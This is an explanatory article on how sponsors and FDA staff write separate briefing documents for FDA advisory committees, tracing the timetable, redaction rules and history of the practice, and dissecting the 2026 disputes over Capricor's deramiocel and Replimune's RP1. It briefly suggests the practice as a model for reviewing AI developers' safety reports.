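# Separate sponsor and agency briefing documents at FDA advisory committees, and whether AI deployment decisions could use them

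## What is an FDA advisory committee, and why does it receive two briefing documents?

An advisory committee of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is a group of outside experts and representatives that meets in public to advise the agency, often on whether to approve a drug, vaccine or medical device. Before the meeting, members usually receive two briefing documents covering the same evidence. The company that wants approval writes one, and FDA staff write the other. At the meeting, the committee questions both parties, discusses the agency's questions, and usually votes.

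AI developers also write reports on the safety of their own systems, and outside bodies sometimes review those reports. The FDA's practice is therefore a possible model for AI deployment decisions.

### From application to panel

The FDA decides whether companies may sell new medical products in the United States. Until 1962, a drug's maker had to satisfy the agency only that the drug was safe. The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of that year also required the FDA to establish that a drug works (Daval and Kesselheim 2023, *Building Public Trust in Scientific Decision Making through Expert Advisory Committees*). In practice, reviewers weigh a product's benefits against its risks for a stated use and group of patients.

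The sponsor is the company or other party that applies to the FDA. It submits a new drug application for a drug, a biologics license application for a vaccine or similar product, or a premarket approval application for the highest-risk devices. The submission contains the clinical trial results, the laboratory and manufacturing evidence, and the sponsor's proposed labeling. A team of FDA physicians, statisticians, pharmacologists and other specialists then reviews it. Drug applications normally include data on individual patients, so the team does not have to rely on the sponsor's summary. It can rerun the sponsor's analyses, try different ones, and check whether the sponsor followed the plan it wrote before the trial.

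The FDA can finish all this without outside advice, and it mostly decides for itself whether to call a panel. It has done so less often in recent years. According to the FDA's public explainer, the director of the division reviewing the product usually makes the decision. Regulations from 1979 list high-priority categories, including possible therapeutic advances, products with a narrow margin between benefit and risk, and matters of major scientific or public controversy, but Daval and Kesselheim call these priorities functionally nonbinding. But under a 2007 law, when a drug or biological product contains no previously approved active ingredient, the FDA must either refer it to a panel or summarize in the decision letter its reasons for not doing so.

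In 2008 the FDA proposed that any one of three criteria would generally be enough to convene a panel: strong public interest, a high degree of controversy, or a need for special expertise, according to the law firm McGuireWoods's *New FDA Advisory Committee Guidelines* (2008). For devices, the FDA's *Procedures for Meetings of the Medical Devices Advisory Committee* (2017) gives more concrete reasons, such as a novel technology likely to change clinical practice, a trial that did not meet its main goals, or large amounts of missing data. The sponsor of a premarket approval application can also ask for a panel, and the FDA will convene one unless a panel has already reviewed substantially the same information.

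Panels therefore review applications that tend to be more novel, doubtful or contested than the typical one, which affects how to interpret any statistic about their votes.

### Who sits on a panel

The FDA has about 30 advisory committees, according to *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The medical device committee has 18 specialist panels. Standing members serve terms of up to four years. A committee ordinarily has nine standing members, including the chair, according to the FDA's explainer, but the charters of the two committees that consider opioid painkillers provide for 11 voting members each. The agency also appoints temporary members with expertise in the product or disease under discussion, so a meeting can have many more members than the standing committee. GAO counted an average of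 about 29 invited members per meeting across 17 opioid-related meetings between June 2018 and May 2025, some of them joint sessions of the two committees.

Most members are scientists and clinicians, and they vote. The rules for the others depend on the kind of panel:

| Member | Drug panels | Device panels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scientific or technical member | Votes | Votes |
| Consumer representative | Can vote if technically qualified | Does not vote |
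| Patient representative | Can vote if technically qualified | May attend as a non-voting representative |
| Industry representative | Does not vote | Does not vote |

The industry representative speaks for the affected industry as a whole, not for the sponsor, according to the FDA's *Advisory Committee Membership Types*. Even so, in April 2025 the FDA announced that it would stop employees of regulated companies from serving as members wherever the law allowed, with rare exceptions for expertise it could not find elsewhere. The practical effect may be small, because industry representatives already had no vote and a 1997 law "has been interpreted" to require an industry representative on newer committees, according to one expert quoted in BioSpace's *Banning Industry From FDA Adcomms Won’t ‘Move the Needle Much’*.

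Voting members face stricter rules. They disclose their financial interests before each meeting, and the FDA either excludes a member with a conflict or grants a waiver because it needs that person's expertise. Across the 17 opioid meetings, GAO found 15 recusals and one financial waiver among 496 invitations. Members can have ties other than investments and consulting fees. Millman (2026), in *Patient and Consumer Reps on FDA Advisory Committees*, reported a study that found frequent links between patient and consumer representatives and groups with pharmaceutical funding. In September 2026, the FDA (2026) opened a nationwide search for scientific voting members and consumer representatives.

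The FDA makes the final decision. It says it generally follows the panel's advice, but it has no legal duty to do so. In 2021 it approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, although no panel member had voted in favor at the advisory meeting.

### The meeting day

A meeting takes up most of a working day. The FDA's *Cellular, Tissue, and Gene Therapies Advisory Committee July 29, 2026 Meeting Announcement* (2026), for example, lists a meeting from 9:30 a.m. to 4:50 p.m. that the public can attend in person or online. The sponsor usually presents first. The agency's device guidance, which has the most detailed timings, generally gives the sponsor 60 minutes to present its case, or up to 90 by arrangement. FDA staff then present their own assessment under the same limits. For devices, these equal limits have a basis in statute, which requires that the sponsor have the same opportunity as the government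 to take part in the meeting.

Panel members question both parties. The meeting also includes an open public hearing, where patients, doctors, advocacy groups and anyone else who has signed up may speak. The hearing lasts at least an hour unless the speakers finish sooner. The FDA encourages these speakers to disclose financial interests but cannot compel them to. GAO counted 137 such presentations at the opioid meetings, and the speakers made disclosure statements in 109 of them. Most reported no financial interest, but several said that the company whose drug was under review had paid for their travel or lodging.

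The members then hold a discussion, which on device panels means deliberating for about an hour and then taking FDA's questions one at a time. The chair has to protect that time and balance the treatment of the sponsor and FDA. Just before a device vote, the sponsor, FDA and the non-voting representatives can each sum up.

FDA staff write the voting questions. For a device's premarket approval application, there are normally three: whether there is reasonable assurance that the device is safe, whether there is reasonable assurance that it is effective, and whether its probable benefits outweigh its probable risks. The FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) advises staff to avoid leading questions, keep qualifiers to a minimum, and clear up any confusion about the wording before the vote begins.

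Committee members all vote at the same time. The FDA recommended this in 2008 because research on sequential voting suggested that later voters may follow earlier ones, perhaps without noticing. It rejected secret ballots because it thought the public should be able to match each opinion to the expert who holds it. So an official reads out each member's name and vote, and members can then explain their votes.

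Members' explanations of their votes can matter as much as the count, which doesn't show their reasons. A member may vote "no" on the exact use in the question but favor approval for a narrower group of patients. On device panels, members who vote "no" also say whether a different indication, restrictions on use or other controls would have changed their answer.

### Why there are two documents

Providing two briefing documents is more an established practice than a legal requirement. The FDA's main guidance on briefing materials, *Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008), does not require both, and the agency, the sponsor or both may write the package. The FDA prepares its own document for most meetings, and a sponsor that wants the panel to read its case in advance has to submit one on time.

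The case for two documents is that the sponsor and the FDA have different knowledge and interests. The sponsor designed the product and ran the trials, so it can explain choices that an outsider might misread. But it also stands to earn or lose a great deal of money, and it writes to persuade. The FDA says sponsors should leave out promotional or misleading statements, including speculation about clinical or commercial implications that the data do not support. When the agency posts the sponsor's document, it adds a notice that the statements are the sponsor's and that the agency does not necessarily agree with them.

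Panel members have the material for only a few weeks, far too short a time to redo a statistical review. They therefore depend on the FDA's review team, which has checked the sponsor's account against the data.

A dispute from July 2026 shows the value of that check. The company Capricor had applied for approval of deramiocel, a cell therapy, for heart disease in patients with Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Capricor announced that the therapy had met its trial's primary endpoint, the main outcome a trial is designed to measure, by slowing decline in upper-limb function by 54% (P = .029), as NeurologyLive (2026) recounted. The FDA's reviewers concluded that the trial had missed its primary and secondary endpoints under the original statistical analysis plan, and they raised concerns about the company's later changes to the endpoint definitions, according to The Pharma Letter's *FDA panel raises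 doubts over Capricor’s deramiocel data ahead of DMD review* (2026). A panel member who read only the company's account could have concluded that the trial was a clear success.

The FDA's document is a reviewer's assessment, not a case against the sponsor, and the reviewers may agree with the sponsor on most or all points. They can also criticize the data without recommending rejection. In June 2026, agency scientists pointed out shortcomings in the data for Moderna's flu vaccine (Alvarado 2026, *FDA staff scrutinizes evidence supporting Moderna’s flu vaccine*). Two days later, the panel backed the vaccine unanimously (Alvarado 2026, *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel*). Sometimes the agency holds a meeting mainly to let the public watch experts examine strong evidence. Daval and Kesselheim credit the panels of December 2020 with helping the first Covid-19 vaccines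 gain wider acceptance.

The panel is the only participant with no document of its own to defend, since the sponsor writes one briefing document and FDA staff write the other. FDA staff also write the voting questions, and the agency then makes the decision, so the FDA is not a neutral third party.

### How the documents became public

The FDA began consulting outside experts in the 1960s, long before the public had access to their advice, because it lacked the staff to judge whether drugs worked. Between 1966 and 1970, panels organized for the agency by the National Academy of Sciences and the National Research Council reviewed more than 4,000 drug formulations that had reached the market on evidence of safety alone.

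By then advisory committees had spread across the federal government, and Congress worried that many were wasteful and gave industry improper influence over policy. In response, it passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. Under section 10(b), a government body that gives documents to an advisory committee must make them available to the public, except for material exempt under the Freedom of Information Act, such as trade secrets.

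That did not settle when the public would see them. A document released after the vote is of little use to someone who wants to speak at the hearing. In January 1999 the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen sued the FDA under both laws to get the materials before meetings. Public Citizen's *After Being Pressured, FDA Posts Committee Materials on Web* (2001) restates the group's argument that companies tightly manage information about their products, so the briefing materials were often the only objective source open to the public.

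The FDA changed its policy during the dispute. In *Disclosure of Materials Provided to Advisory Committees*, issued in December 1999, it committed to releasing drug-panel materials before or at the meeting, whenever practicable, from January 1, 2000. Public Citizen says the settlement came that same January and set a deadline of 24 hours before a meeting. The Pink Sheet, a trade publication, reported a July 6 settlement covering only non-confidential meetings in *Public Citizen/FDA Settlement Will Speed Access To Advisory Committee Info*. This was probably an earlier, partial agreement.

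The rule meant to show the public what panel members saw may also have led the FDA to give members less information. An FDA official told a professional meeting that the agency would ask its panels narrower questions so that it could give them less information from drug applications. The Pink Sheet presented this as a response to the lawsuit.

Draft policies for biological products and devices followed in 2001. In August 2008 the FDA replaced its earlier drafts with a single guidance for all open meetings, which set the current norm that both documents go online at least two full business days before the meeting. Panel members receive complete copies, while the public version omits trade secrets and other exempt material. Members may not discuss the omitted parts in open session, and the FDA warns sponsors that they will struggle to claim confidentiality for anything they intend to present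 there. A sponsor therefore generally has to make public any evidence it wants to rely on in front of the panel.

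## How are the two documents written, exchanged and published?

The FDA's 2008 guidance on briefing materials sets out a timetable in business days before the meeting, counting only days when the agency is officially open. The guidance is not legally binding, so FDA staff and sponsors can depart from it, but the FDA does not intend to forward a sponsor's document that arrives late.

The timetable seems to have changed little since 2008. The FDA's web page for its guidance *Preparation and Public Availability of Information Given to Advisory Committee Members* (2008) lists the guidance as final, and the agency gave the same posting deadline when it announced a panel for July 2026.

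### From notice to posting

If the public may read all of a sponsor's briefing document, the sponsor marks it "Available for Public Release" and submits it once, 22 business days before the meeting. If the sponsor claims some content is confidential, it submits a complete version and a redacted one 20 business days earlier than that, because FDA staff have to check the proposed deletions.

The table applies the guidance's timetable to the panel of July 30, 2026, which considered RP1, a modified herpes virus that doctors inject into melanoma tumors. The company Replimune wanted approval to sell RP1 for use with nivolumab, an existing immunotherapy drug. The table counts back from the meeting and skips three federal holidays. Its dates are those the guidance implies, not a record of when each party acted.

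| Business days before | Date in 2026 | Step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 55 | May 11 | FDA notifies the sponsor and explains the meeting's focus |
| 42 | May 29 | Sponsor submits complete and redacted versions, if it claims confidential content |
| 28 | June 18 | FDA gives its final decision on those redactions |
| 22 | June 29 | Sponsor submits its final document |
| 21 to 14 | June 30 to July 10 | FDA sends both complete documents to panel members, and sends the sponsor the public version of its own |
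| 13 to 9 | July 13 to 17 | Sponsor raises any concerns about what the FDA's document would disclose |
| 7 | July 21 | FDA settles those concerns and submits both documents for posting |
| At least 2 full days | By July 27 | FDA posts both documents together |
| 0 | July 30 | Panel meets |

Replimune marked its document for public release, so its deadline was June 29 and the steps at days 42 and 28 did not apply. But the early part of the timetable cannot have run normally. The FDA had already turned the application down twice, and it did not receive the latest version until June 2 (FDA, *BLA Second Resubmission Clinical Review*, 2026), three weeks after day 55. The goal date for a decision was August 2, so the whole review had fewer business days than the guidance allows for preparing a panel.

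BioCentury's *Upcoming FDA adcomms will test post-Makary independence* (2026) reported the meeting on June 26. The official notice, the Federal Register's *Cellular, Tissue, and Gene Therapies Advisory Committee; Notice of Meeting* (2026), followed on July 8. That was 22 days before the meeting, and federal rules normally require at least 15.

Under the timetable, panel members have both documents at least 20 days before the meeting, while the public may have only two full business days to read them. The agency previously posted them one business day ahead, and Pink Sheet's *FDA Aims To Up Transparency By Making Panel Materials Public Sooner* described the change as a doubling of the lead time.

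Publishing the documents two days before a meeting is too late for some kinds of public participation. For the July 29 panel on Capricor's cell therapy deramiocel, the FDA promised to pass written comments to the committee if they arrived by July 20, and asked would-be speakers to apply by July 15. The briefing documents apparently came out between the stock market's close on Friday, July 24, and its opening on Monday, July 27. Over that weekend Capricor's share price fell from $19.83 to $5.87, according to Pharmaceutical Technology. So anyone who met the July 20 deadline wrote without having seen either document. The FDA accepted comments until July 28, but promised only that the agency itself would consider the later ones.

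### What the public does not see

By default, the FDA publishes the material that a panel needs to judge a product, including summaries of the clinical and laboratory results, summaries of adverse reactions, trial protocols, statistical analyses and the proposed labeling. A sponsor can keep any of this material secret only by showing that disclosure would probably cause it substantial competitive harm. The FDA acknowledges that some of this information might count as confidential earlier in a product's development, but considers it appropriate to release once a panel is about to discuss it in public.

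The agency generally withholds manufacturing processes, quality-control information, supplier names, production costs and product failure rates. It also withholds anything that would invade a patient's privacy, along with raw data, which it defines as complete sets of case report forms, tabulations or line-by-line listings. The public can therefore compare the two sides' arguments and summaries but cannot redo either side's calculations.

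A sponsor that wants redactions has to explain each one in detail and mark how much text is missing, for example with a note that "two paragraphs have been deleted." FDA staff reply on day 34, and the two sides have until day 29 to discuss any disagreement. The agency decides on day 28. If it rejects a redaction, the sponsor can accept publication or go to federal court, in which case the FDA holds back the disputed material and may postpone the meeting. The sponsor can also remove the material from its document, but then panel members do not get it from the sponsor either. The sponsor cannot add anything new at that point.

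Neither panel members nor the sponsor may discuss confidential material in open session, so once the FDA agrees that something is confidential, the sponsor should not bring it up in public to win an argument. FDA regulations allow the agency to close part of a meeting, but never all of it. According to the FDA's 2017 device guidance, the industry representative on a device panel receives only the redacted package.

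### What each document contains

The RP1 documents differ in length and emphasis. These are approximate page counts from their tables of contents, leaving out front matter and references:

| Subject | FDA | Replimune |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Executive summary | 6 | 7 |
| Disease, product and regulatory history | 8 | 10 |
| Evidence that the product works | 23 | 31 |
| Safety | 3 | 5 |
| Conclusions, or benefits and risks | 2 | 4 |

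Replimune's *Advisory Committee Meeting Briefing Materials* argues for approval throughout. It begins with the need for new melanoma treatments, explains why the company ran a trial with no comparison group, and then covers the trial's design, patients, results and safety record. Some headings state conclusions, including one that calls the trial "Adequate and Well-Controlled," the legal term for the kind of study required for approval.

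FDA staff organized their document (FDA, 2026) around three problems. The company's way of measuring tumor response made the results hard to interpret. The trial could not separate the effect of RP1 from the effect of nivolumab. Without a comparison group, the survival data could not show whether the treatment helped. Most of the efficacy pages cover the first two problems in detail, with tables of individual patients whose results the reviewers questioned. The executive summary ends with draft discussion points and a draft voting question, the parts that most directly shape what the panel does.

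This arrangement seems to be the biologics center's usual one. The FDA (2026) document on deramiocel follows nearly the same order: an executive summary with draft discussion points, then background, issues and conclusions. Older packages were less finished. The device center described one kind in FDA's *Availability of Information Given to Advisory Committee Members* (2001), a draft that the 2008 guidance replaced. That package could include the center's correspondence with the sponsor, preliminary reviews, internal memoranda and slides. A panel member in 2001 might have seen more of the reviewers' working papers, but would have had to piece together the argument from them.

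### Tone and disclaimers

The FDA tells sponsors to leave out statements that are promotional, misleading, defamatory, irrelevant or intemperate. If a sponsor's document still contains promotional or misleading statements, the agency may post a correction beside it. The guidance contains no matching rule for the tone of the FDA's own document.

The published RP1 documents suggest that the agency applies the rule loosely. Replimune wrote of a "remarkably improved" period without disease progression and argued that splitting its patients into narrower groups "would deny treatment opportunity to those in great need." FDA staff were also pointed, writing that they had recommended waiting for early results from a randomized trial and that the company "did not heed this advice."

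Both documents carry disclaimers. In its notice on the sponsor's document, the FDA makes clear that it has not reached a final decision. The FDA's document opens with a warning that its conclusions may not be the final position of the individual reviewers or their office, and that it may not cover every issue relevant to the decision.

The RP1 resubmission shows why that warning can matter. The clinical reviewers' memo recommended a "complete response," the FDA's term for declining to approve an application in its present form. The panel voted 10 to 3 in RP1's favor, and the agency approved it a week later, on August 6 (Rao, 2026, *The FDA AdComm Reboot*). A panel member who took the FDA's briefing document as a forecast of the agency's decision would have been wrong.

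### Whether the two sides answer each other

The sponsor's final document is due on day 22, and the FDA sends out its own later, between days 21 and 14, so agency staff have at least a chance to read the sponsor's case and adjust theirs. When a sponsor claims confidential content, such as trade secrets, the review staff get its draft on day 41, roughly four weeks before their own deadline, which gives them much longer to study its argument.

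The sponsor cannot respond to the FDA's document in its own, which is already final by the time it sees the FDA's. It may then object that the FDA is about to reveal confidential information, but the timetable gives it no opportunity to dispute the FDA's analysis in writing. The sponsor also cannot surprise the reviewers with new data, because it must already have submitted any data in its document to the FDA.

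Gede argues in *To Join Or Not To Join* that sponsors write their documents "effectively in the dark." According to Gede, a drug company usually learns exactly which issues will go to the panel only when the FDA's document arrives, 20 calendar days before the meeting, because the agency tends to be vague about them in earlier meetings during the review. The company has to guess, so it covers more ground to be safe, which helps explain why sponsors' documents are often longer. Gede is an executive at 3D Communications, a firm that prepares companies for these panels, and was arguing against the combined documents that the FDA favors for cancer drugs. Those require the sponsor to submit even earlier. But the order of events Gede describes matches the guidance.

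How much a sponsor knows about the agency's objections when it writes its document varies by case. Replimune knew from two rejection letters and a September 2025 meeting with the agency that the FDA doubted whether RP1 added anything to nivolumab. So it argued from published studies that nivolumab alone would shrink tumors in no more than about 5% to 7% of patients like those in its trial, compared with the 33.6% it reported for the combination. FDA staff rejected that argument in their document, saying that the patients in the published studies varied too much to provide a reliable benchmark. Replimune could not reply in writing.

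The two sides engaged less with each other on measurement. FDA staff included tables on patients who continued treatment after their cancer progressed, on tumors that doctors injected again, on surgery and biopsies that might have distorted the results, and on patients whose response status depended on tissue analysis. The agency had raised concerns about response assessment at the September 2025 meeting, but none of Replimune's headings or table titles deals with how these procedures affected the measured response. According to Rao, the agency's more conservative analysis put the response rate at 15.7%, less than half the company's figure.

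Replimune also prepared the panel for a different question from the one the FDA drafted. In its document, the company twice framed the question as whether the data "provide substantial evidence of effectiveness in the proposed indication," which is the legal standard for approval. This was a reasonable guess, since the FDA asked the deramiocel panel about almost exactly that point a day earlier. For RP1, however, the agency's draft voting question about the IGNYTE trial was "Are the efficacy results from IGNYTE evaluable and clinically meaningful?" A member could vote yes and still think the trial fell short of the legal standard. The question also combines whether anyone can interpret the results with whether they would matter to patients, so a "no" would not show which test the results had failed.

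The FDA can use its document to answer the sponsor's, at least in part, while the sponsor can answer only what the agency has told it earlier. The sponsor's first chance to reply to the FDA's document in front of the panel is its presentation. Pharmaceutical Technology reported that Capricor's chief executive opened the company's talk by challenging the FDA's document directly. The company had already commented on the briefing materials in a press release two days before the meeting (Capricor (2026)). But panel members hear a reply made in the presentation only once, on the day they vote, with little time to check it. The sponsor also usually presents first, so FDA staff can respond to its reply, though their slides may add little new. For example, the outline in *BLA 125827 Vusolimogene oderparepvec (RP1)*, the FDA's talk on Replimune's product, lists the same three issues as the briefing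 document (Agrawal (2026)).

Errata and addenda do even less to fix the problem with the sequence. The 2008 timetable has no step for either, and the FDA's power to post corrections covers only the sponsor's document. The device center's 2001 draft allowed last-minute changes to packages and presentations, but the center planned to update its website after the meeting, too late to affect the vote.

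### How the device center differs

The drug and biologics centers broadly follow the 2008 timetable for separate documents. Most drug offices outside oncology seemed likely to keep separate documents, according to Citeline's *Point-Counterpoint*. The device center uses the same deadlines, but Gede says that it and device makers also exchange draft executive summaries and comment on them before panel members receive anything. Gede recommends that the other centers do the same.

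The FDA's 2017 device guidance offers the sponsor somewhat less than that, but more than the 2008 guidance does. The sponsor can ask for a call or meeting to discuss preparation soon after learning that its product is going to a panel. After the sponsor submits a draft on day 42, it and the FDA may talk informally until day 22 about redactions and whether the briefing materials are accurate, relevant and complete. The sponsor then receives the full package that goes to the panel, including the FDA's draft discussion questions and its voting questions.

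About five business days before the meeting, the sponsor and the FDA also exchange draft slides. The sponsor must mark any slide that contains data the FDA has not reviewed. If the sponsor submits significant new data between days 55 and 22, the center may postpone the meeting or go ahead with a prominent warning in the package. After day 22, the center will not consider new material for the package. A device sponsor has a statutory right to an equal part in the meeting, which can include time to correct misstatements of fact if the chair allows it.

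These steps give a device maker a better chance of finding an error in the FDA's account before the panel hears it, but no control over what the panel decides. The FDA still writes the voting questions, and members vote on the intended use described in the FDA's executive summary, even if the discussion has persuaded them that a narrower use would be better.

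## How do disagreements between the documents reach the panel?

The sponsor and the FDA usually work from the same patient data, so most conflicts between their briefing documents are about analysis: which patients to count, which measurement to use, and how to handle missing results. Panel members first read about these conflicts in the briefing documents, including in the FDA's list of issues. The conflicts come up again in the two presentations, the answers to the panel's questions, and the wording of the voting question.

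The July 29, 2026, panel on Capricor's cell therapy deramiocel had to judge an unusually direct disagreement between the company, which said its main trial had succeeded, and FDA staff, who said it had failed.

### One trial, two results

In the trial, HOPE-3, Capricor randomly assigned 106 boys and young men with Duchenne muscular dystrophy to deramiocel or placebo, with four infusions over 12 months. Most could no longer walk. The primary endpoint was arm function on a 42-point scale. The key secondary endpoint was left ventricular ejection fraction, the share of blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that leaves with each beat.

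Capricor's *Deramiocel Sponsor Briefing Document* (2026) and the FDA staff's briefing document both use "prespecified" endpoints to assess HOPE-3, but they use the word differently. A statistical analysis plan commits a company to a method in advance so that it cannot pick the method that gives the best result. Capricor counted a plan as prespecified if the company finished it before unblinding, when it learned who had received the drug. FDA staff wanted a plan that predated the end of the trial's blinded period.

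The first plan, version 1.1, is dated July 19, 2022, about four weeks after the first patient's first visit. The last patient finished the blinded period on June 18, 2025. Capricor wrote version 2.0 in September and version 3.0 on November 24, the day before it unblinded the data. FDA staff found that the company's final analysis departed even from version 3.0.

The table lists the main disputed points. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the drug had no effect. Values below 0.05 are conventionally considered statistically significant.

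| Disputed point | Capricor | FDA review team |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Analysis plan | Version 3.0, with later changes | Version 1.1 |
| Arm function at 12 months | Percent change: 4.55 percentage points better than placebo (p = 0.029) | Change in points: 0.66 better than placebo (p = 0.24) |
| Ejection fraction at 12 months | Ranked change: 11.65 ranks better (p = 0.041), 83 patients | Change in percentage points: 0.04 worse (p = 0.97), 89 patients |
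| Ejection fraction in patients whom Capricor classed as having heart disease | 12.36 ranks better (p = 0.017) | 0.85 percentage points better (p = 0.59) |
| Scarring of the heart | About three fewer affected segments (p = 0.022) | Hard to interpret, with measurements missing for over half the patients |
| Agreement between readers of heart scans | Correlation of 0.88 to 0.89, "excellent" | Average difference of about 3 percentage points |
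| Heart measures in an earlier trial of 20 patients | 21 of 22 favored deramiocel | 3 of 26 reached p < 0.05 |

Capricor's claim that deramiocel slowed the loss of arm function by 54% comes from the second row. Placebo patients lost an average of 8.41% of their score and deramiocel patients lost 3.86%. The difference, 4.55 percentage points, is 54% of the placebo group's loss. In the FDA's analysis, the placebo group lost 2.39 points and the deramiocel group lost 1.73, a slowing of about 28% by the same calculation. Chance could easily explain a difference of that size in a trial this small.

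The 95% confidence interval for the FDA's result runs from 0.45 points in favor of placebo to 1.77 points in favor of deramiocel. This range includes the 1.2-point benefit that Capricor claimed, so the result doesn't prove that deramiocel is useless. But the range also includes zero, so the result doesn't meet the burden of proof that the law places on the sponsor.

### Why the arm results differed

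Capricor said it switched from points to percentages because patients began the trial with scores from 13 to 40, and recent studies suggested that patients and caregivers judge a change relative to what the patient can already do. The company also said that changes in points varied more among patients who started with higher scores, which violates an assumption of the statistical model. FDA staff replied that Capricor had known how much patients differed when it designed the trial, and had allowed for this in the randomization and the model. They added that nobody had established what a given percent change means for a patient.

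This argument takes up a lot of space in both documents, but the switch to percentages made little difference by itself. FDA staff ran both plans with and without Capricor's special handling of two placebo patients, and got these p-values for arm function:

| Plan | All available data kept | Capricor's rules for two placebo patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.1, change in points | 0.24 | 0.11 |
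| Version 3.0, percent change | 0.21 | 0.045 |

The result became significant only with both the new plan and the special handling. Adding another variable, which FDA staff said the company's own criteria excluded, lowered the p-value to the reported 0.029.

One of the two patients left the trial after a life-threatening allergic reaction during the first infusion of placebo, which contained everything in deramiocel except the cells. Capricor assigned this patient the worst score any patient had at each later visit. The other took a prohibited medication and improved, and Capricor discarded this patient's scores from that point on. Both decisions made the placebo group look worse. Three deramiocel patients also left the trial, two of them after reporting side effects, but Capricor assumed they would have done about as well as the treated patients who stayed.

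Assigning the worst score to people who drop out helped the drug in this trial, because the only patient affected was on placebo. Capricor defended the rule as stringent, and it usually is, because it penalizes a drug that people cannot tolerate.

The FDA's account was unfair to Capricor on one point. Staff discussed the worst-score rule as one of two important changes in version 3.0, which was written the day before unblinding. But according to their own timeline, that rule was already in version 1.7, from December 2023, some 18 months before the blinded period ended. Of the two changes, only the rule about prohibited medication first appeared in version 3.0. A panel member who skipped the timeline could have concluded that Capricor had added both rules at the last minute.

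### Why the heart results differed

Capricor ranked all the patients by how much their ejection fraction had changed and compared the two groups' average ranks. The company expected a few extreme results after its earlier trial, and ranking limits their influence. But the result, a difference of 11.65 ranks, has no units, and FDA staff objected that doctors do not measure heart function that way.

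The method also required a scan at both the start and month 12, which excluded 23 of the 106 patients. Six of those had a scan at month 6, so the FDA's analysis could use them. Leaving them out favored the drug, because three of the five who had received deramiocel had lost between about 5 and 15 percentage points of ejection fraction by month 6, while the one on placebo had gained almost 10.

A careful reader could have found the weakness by reading only Capricor's document. In its executive summary, the company wrote that all the main endpoints were statistically significant and that the estimated effect was consistent across all models. The estimates were all in the same direction, but dozens of pages later the company listed three analyses of the ordinary average change in ejection fraction, with p-values of 0.14, 0.20 and 0.31, and acknowledged that the effect reached nominal significance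 "only under certain rank-based models."

Some conflicts in the first table are between correct statements about the same numbers. Capricor had planned for two specialists to read each heart scan, with a third to settle disagreements. Because of a file-transfer fault, the second reader supplied complete results for only 62 of the 83 patients, so Capricor used the first reader's results throughout. For the 62 patients with two readings, the company reported a high correlation between the readers, and the FDA reported the average gap between them. Two readers can put patients in nearly the same order and still differ by 3 points on a typical patient. A difference that large matters when the claimed benefit is about 2.4 points, although random reading errors partly cancel out across a group.

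The counts from the earlier trial, HOPE-2, differ for a similar reason. Capricor counted the measures that favored deramiocel, while FDA staff counted those that passed a significance threshold. With 20 patients, even a real effect would often miss the threshold. But heart measures from the same patients tend to be correlated, so 21 measures favoring the drug are much weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be.

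The two sides also disagreed about which patients had cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle. Capricor wanted approval to treat it, but patients didn't need to have it to join HOPE-3. The company classed 79 of the 106 patients as having it, based on medical history, an ejection fraction of 55% or less, or any scarring on a scan. FDA staff rejected that definition, partly because they considered an ejection fraction between 45% and 55% normal.

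### How each side answered the other

Capricor had to finish its document first, but it could guess many of the points FDA staff would raise. It wrote that the FDA's requests for information had suggested questions about the final analysis plan, so it also included results under versions 1.7 and 2.0, which it said the FDA had reviewed "without further feedback." Both sides accepted that the FDA had not commented on version 2.0. Capricor treated this as support, but FDA staff wrote that the company had not asked for comments on that version, had not incorporated some of their earlier comments, and had never obtained their agreement.

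The FDA's document replies directly to Capricor's, so FDA staff had read the company's case before finishing their own. They warned the panel that the company's results for versions 1.7 and 2.0 did not follow the plans as written.

*Clinical Overview* (Young, 2026), the FDA staff's slide deck for the meeting, includes the agency's own results for version 1.7, which were not in its briefing document. Capricor had reported a benefit of 1.12 points under that plan (p = 0.052), while the FDA got 0.55 points (p = 0.69). FDA staff attribute the gap mainly to Capricor's exclusion of "slow progressors," patients whose genes or early scores predict a slower decline. Capricor had labeled its table as covering the full trial population, but a technical footnote indicates that its estimates apply to patients who were not slow progressors.

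Panel members could not have settled that dispute from the documents, because it took a rerun of the analysis on patient-level data.

Both documents contained errors. Capricor gave two odds ratios, 2.45 and 1.99, for what appears to be the same analysis of ejection fraction. FDA staff gave two estimates for patients without heart disease, −1.26 percentage points in the text and −2.18 in the table. These errors don't change the overall picture, but they show that mistakes can reach the panel uncaught even when each side has an opponent.

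### What the documents told investors

Capricor announced in December 2025 that HOPE-3 had met its endpoints, and its shares rose sharply. For more than seven months, investors had the company's account of the results but not the FDA's analysis. When the briefing documents came out, the share price fell about 70% over a weekend. By comparison, the shares were down about 40% in early trading after the FDA first rejected deramiocel in July 2025, according to BioSpace's *Capricor Plunges on FDA Rejection of DMD Cell Therapy*. The agency had canceled a planned panel before that rejection, so the two sides had no public meeting at which to present competing accounts.

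Pharmaceutical Technology reported that the shares closed at $6.57 on the day of the vote, slightly above the $5.87 they had fallen to. The meeting was due to end after the stock market closed, so the closing price may not reflect the vote.

The fall in the share price shows that the FDA's assessment was news to investors, but not that it was right, because the price also reflects how likely investors think the agency is to act on its staff's view.

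### From the documents to the vote

FDA staff gave the panel an agenda by reducing their long document to two statistical concerns in their slides. They said that Capricor had changed its plan late without adequate justification, and that the results depended too heavily on the method of analysis. Panel members could consider the second concern without deciding which plan was right. Staff had written in their document that results this sensitive to missing data raised serious questions under any version of the plan.

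The agency's draft discussion points were less neutral. The first asked members to discuss the "pre-specified" endpoint of change in ejection fraction, meaning the FDA's choice of measure rather than Capricor's ranks. A member who followed the wording literally would have started from the analysis with a p-value of 0.97.

Capricor presented before the FDA did. The draft agenda in the FDA's *78th Meeting of the Cellular, Tissue, and Gene Therapies Advisory Committee* (2026) scheduled 15 minutes of questions at the end of the company's presentation, followed by lunch, a 90-minute public hearing, and then the FDA's presentation. The agency's opening slides give the same order (Smpokou, 2026, *Introductory Remarks*). Members who wanted to challenge the company in that first round of questions had to rely on what they had read, which is a practical reason to give them the FDA's analysis in writing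 beforehand.

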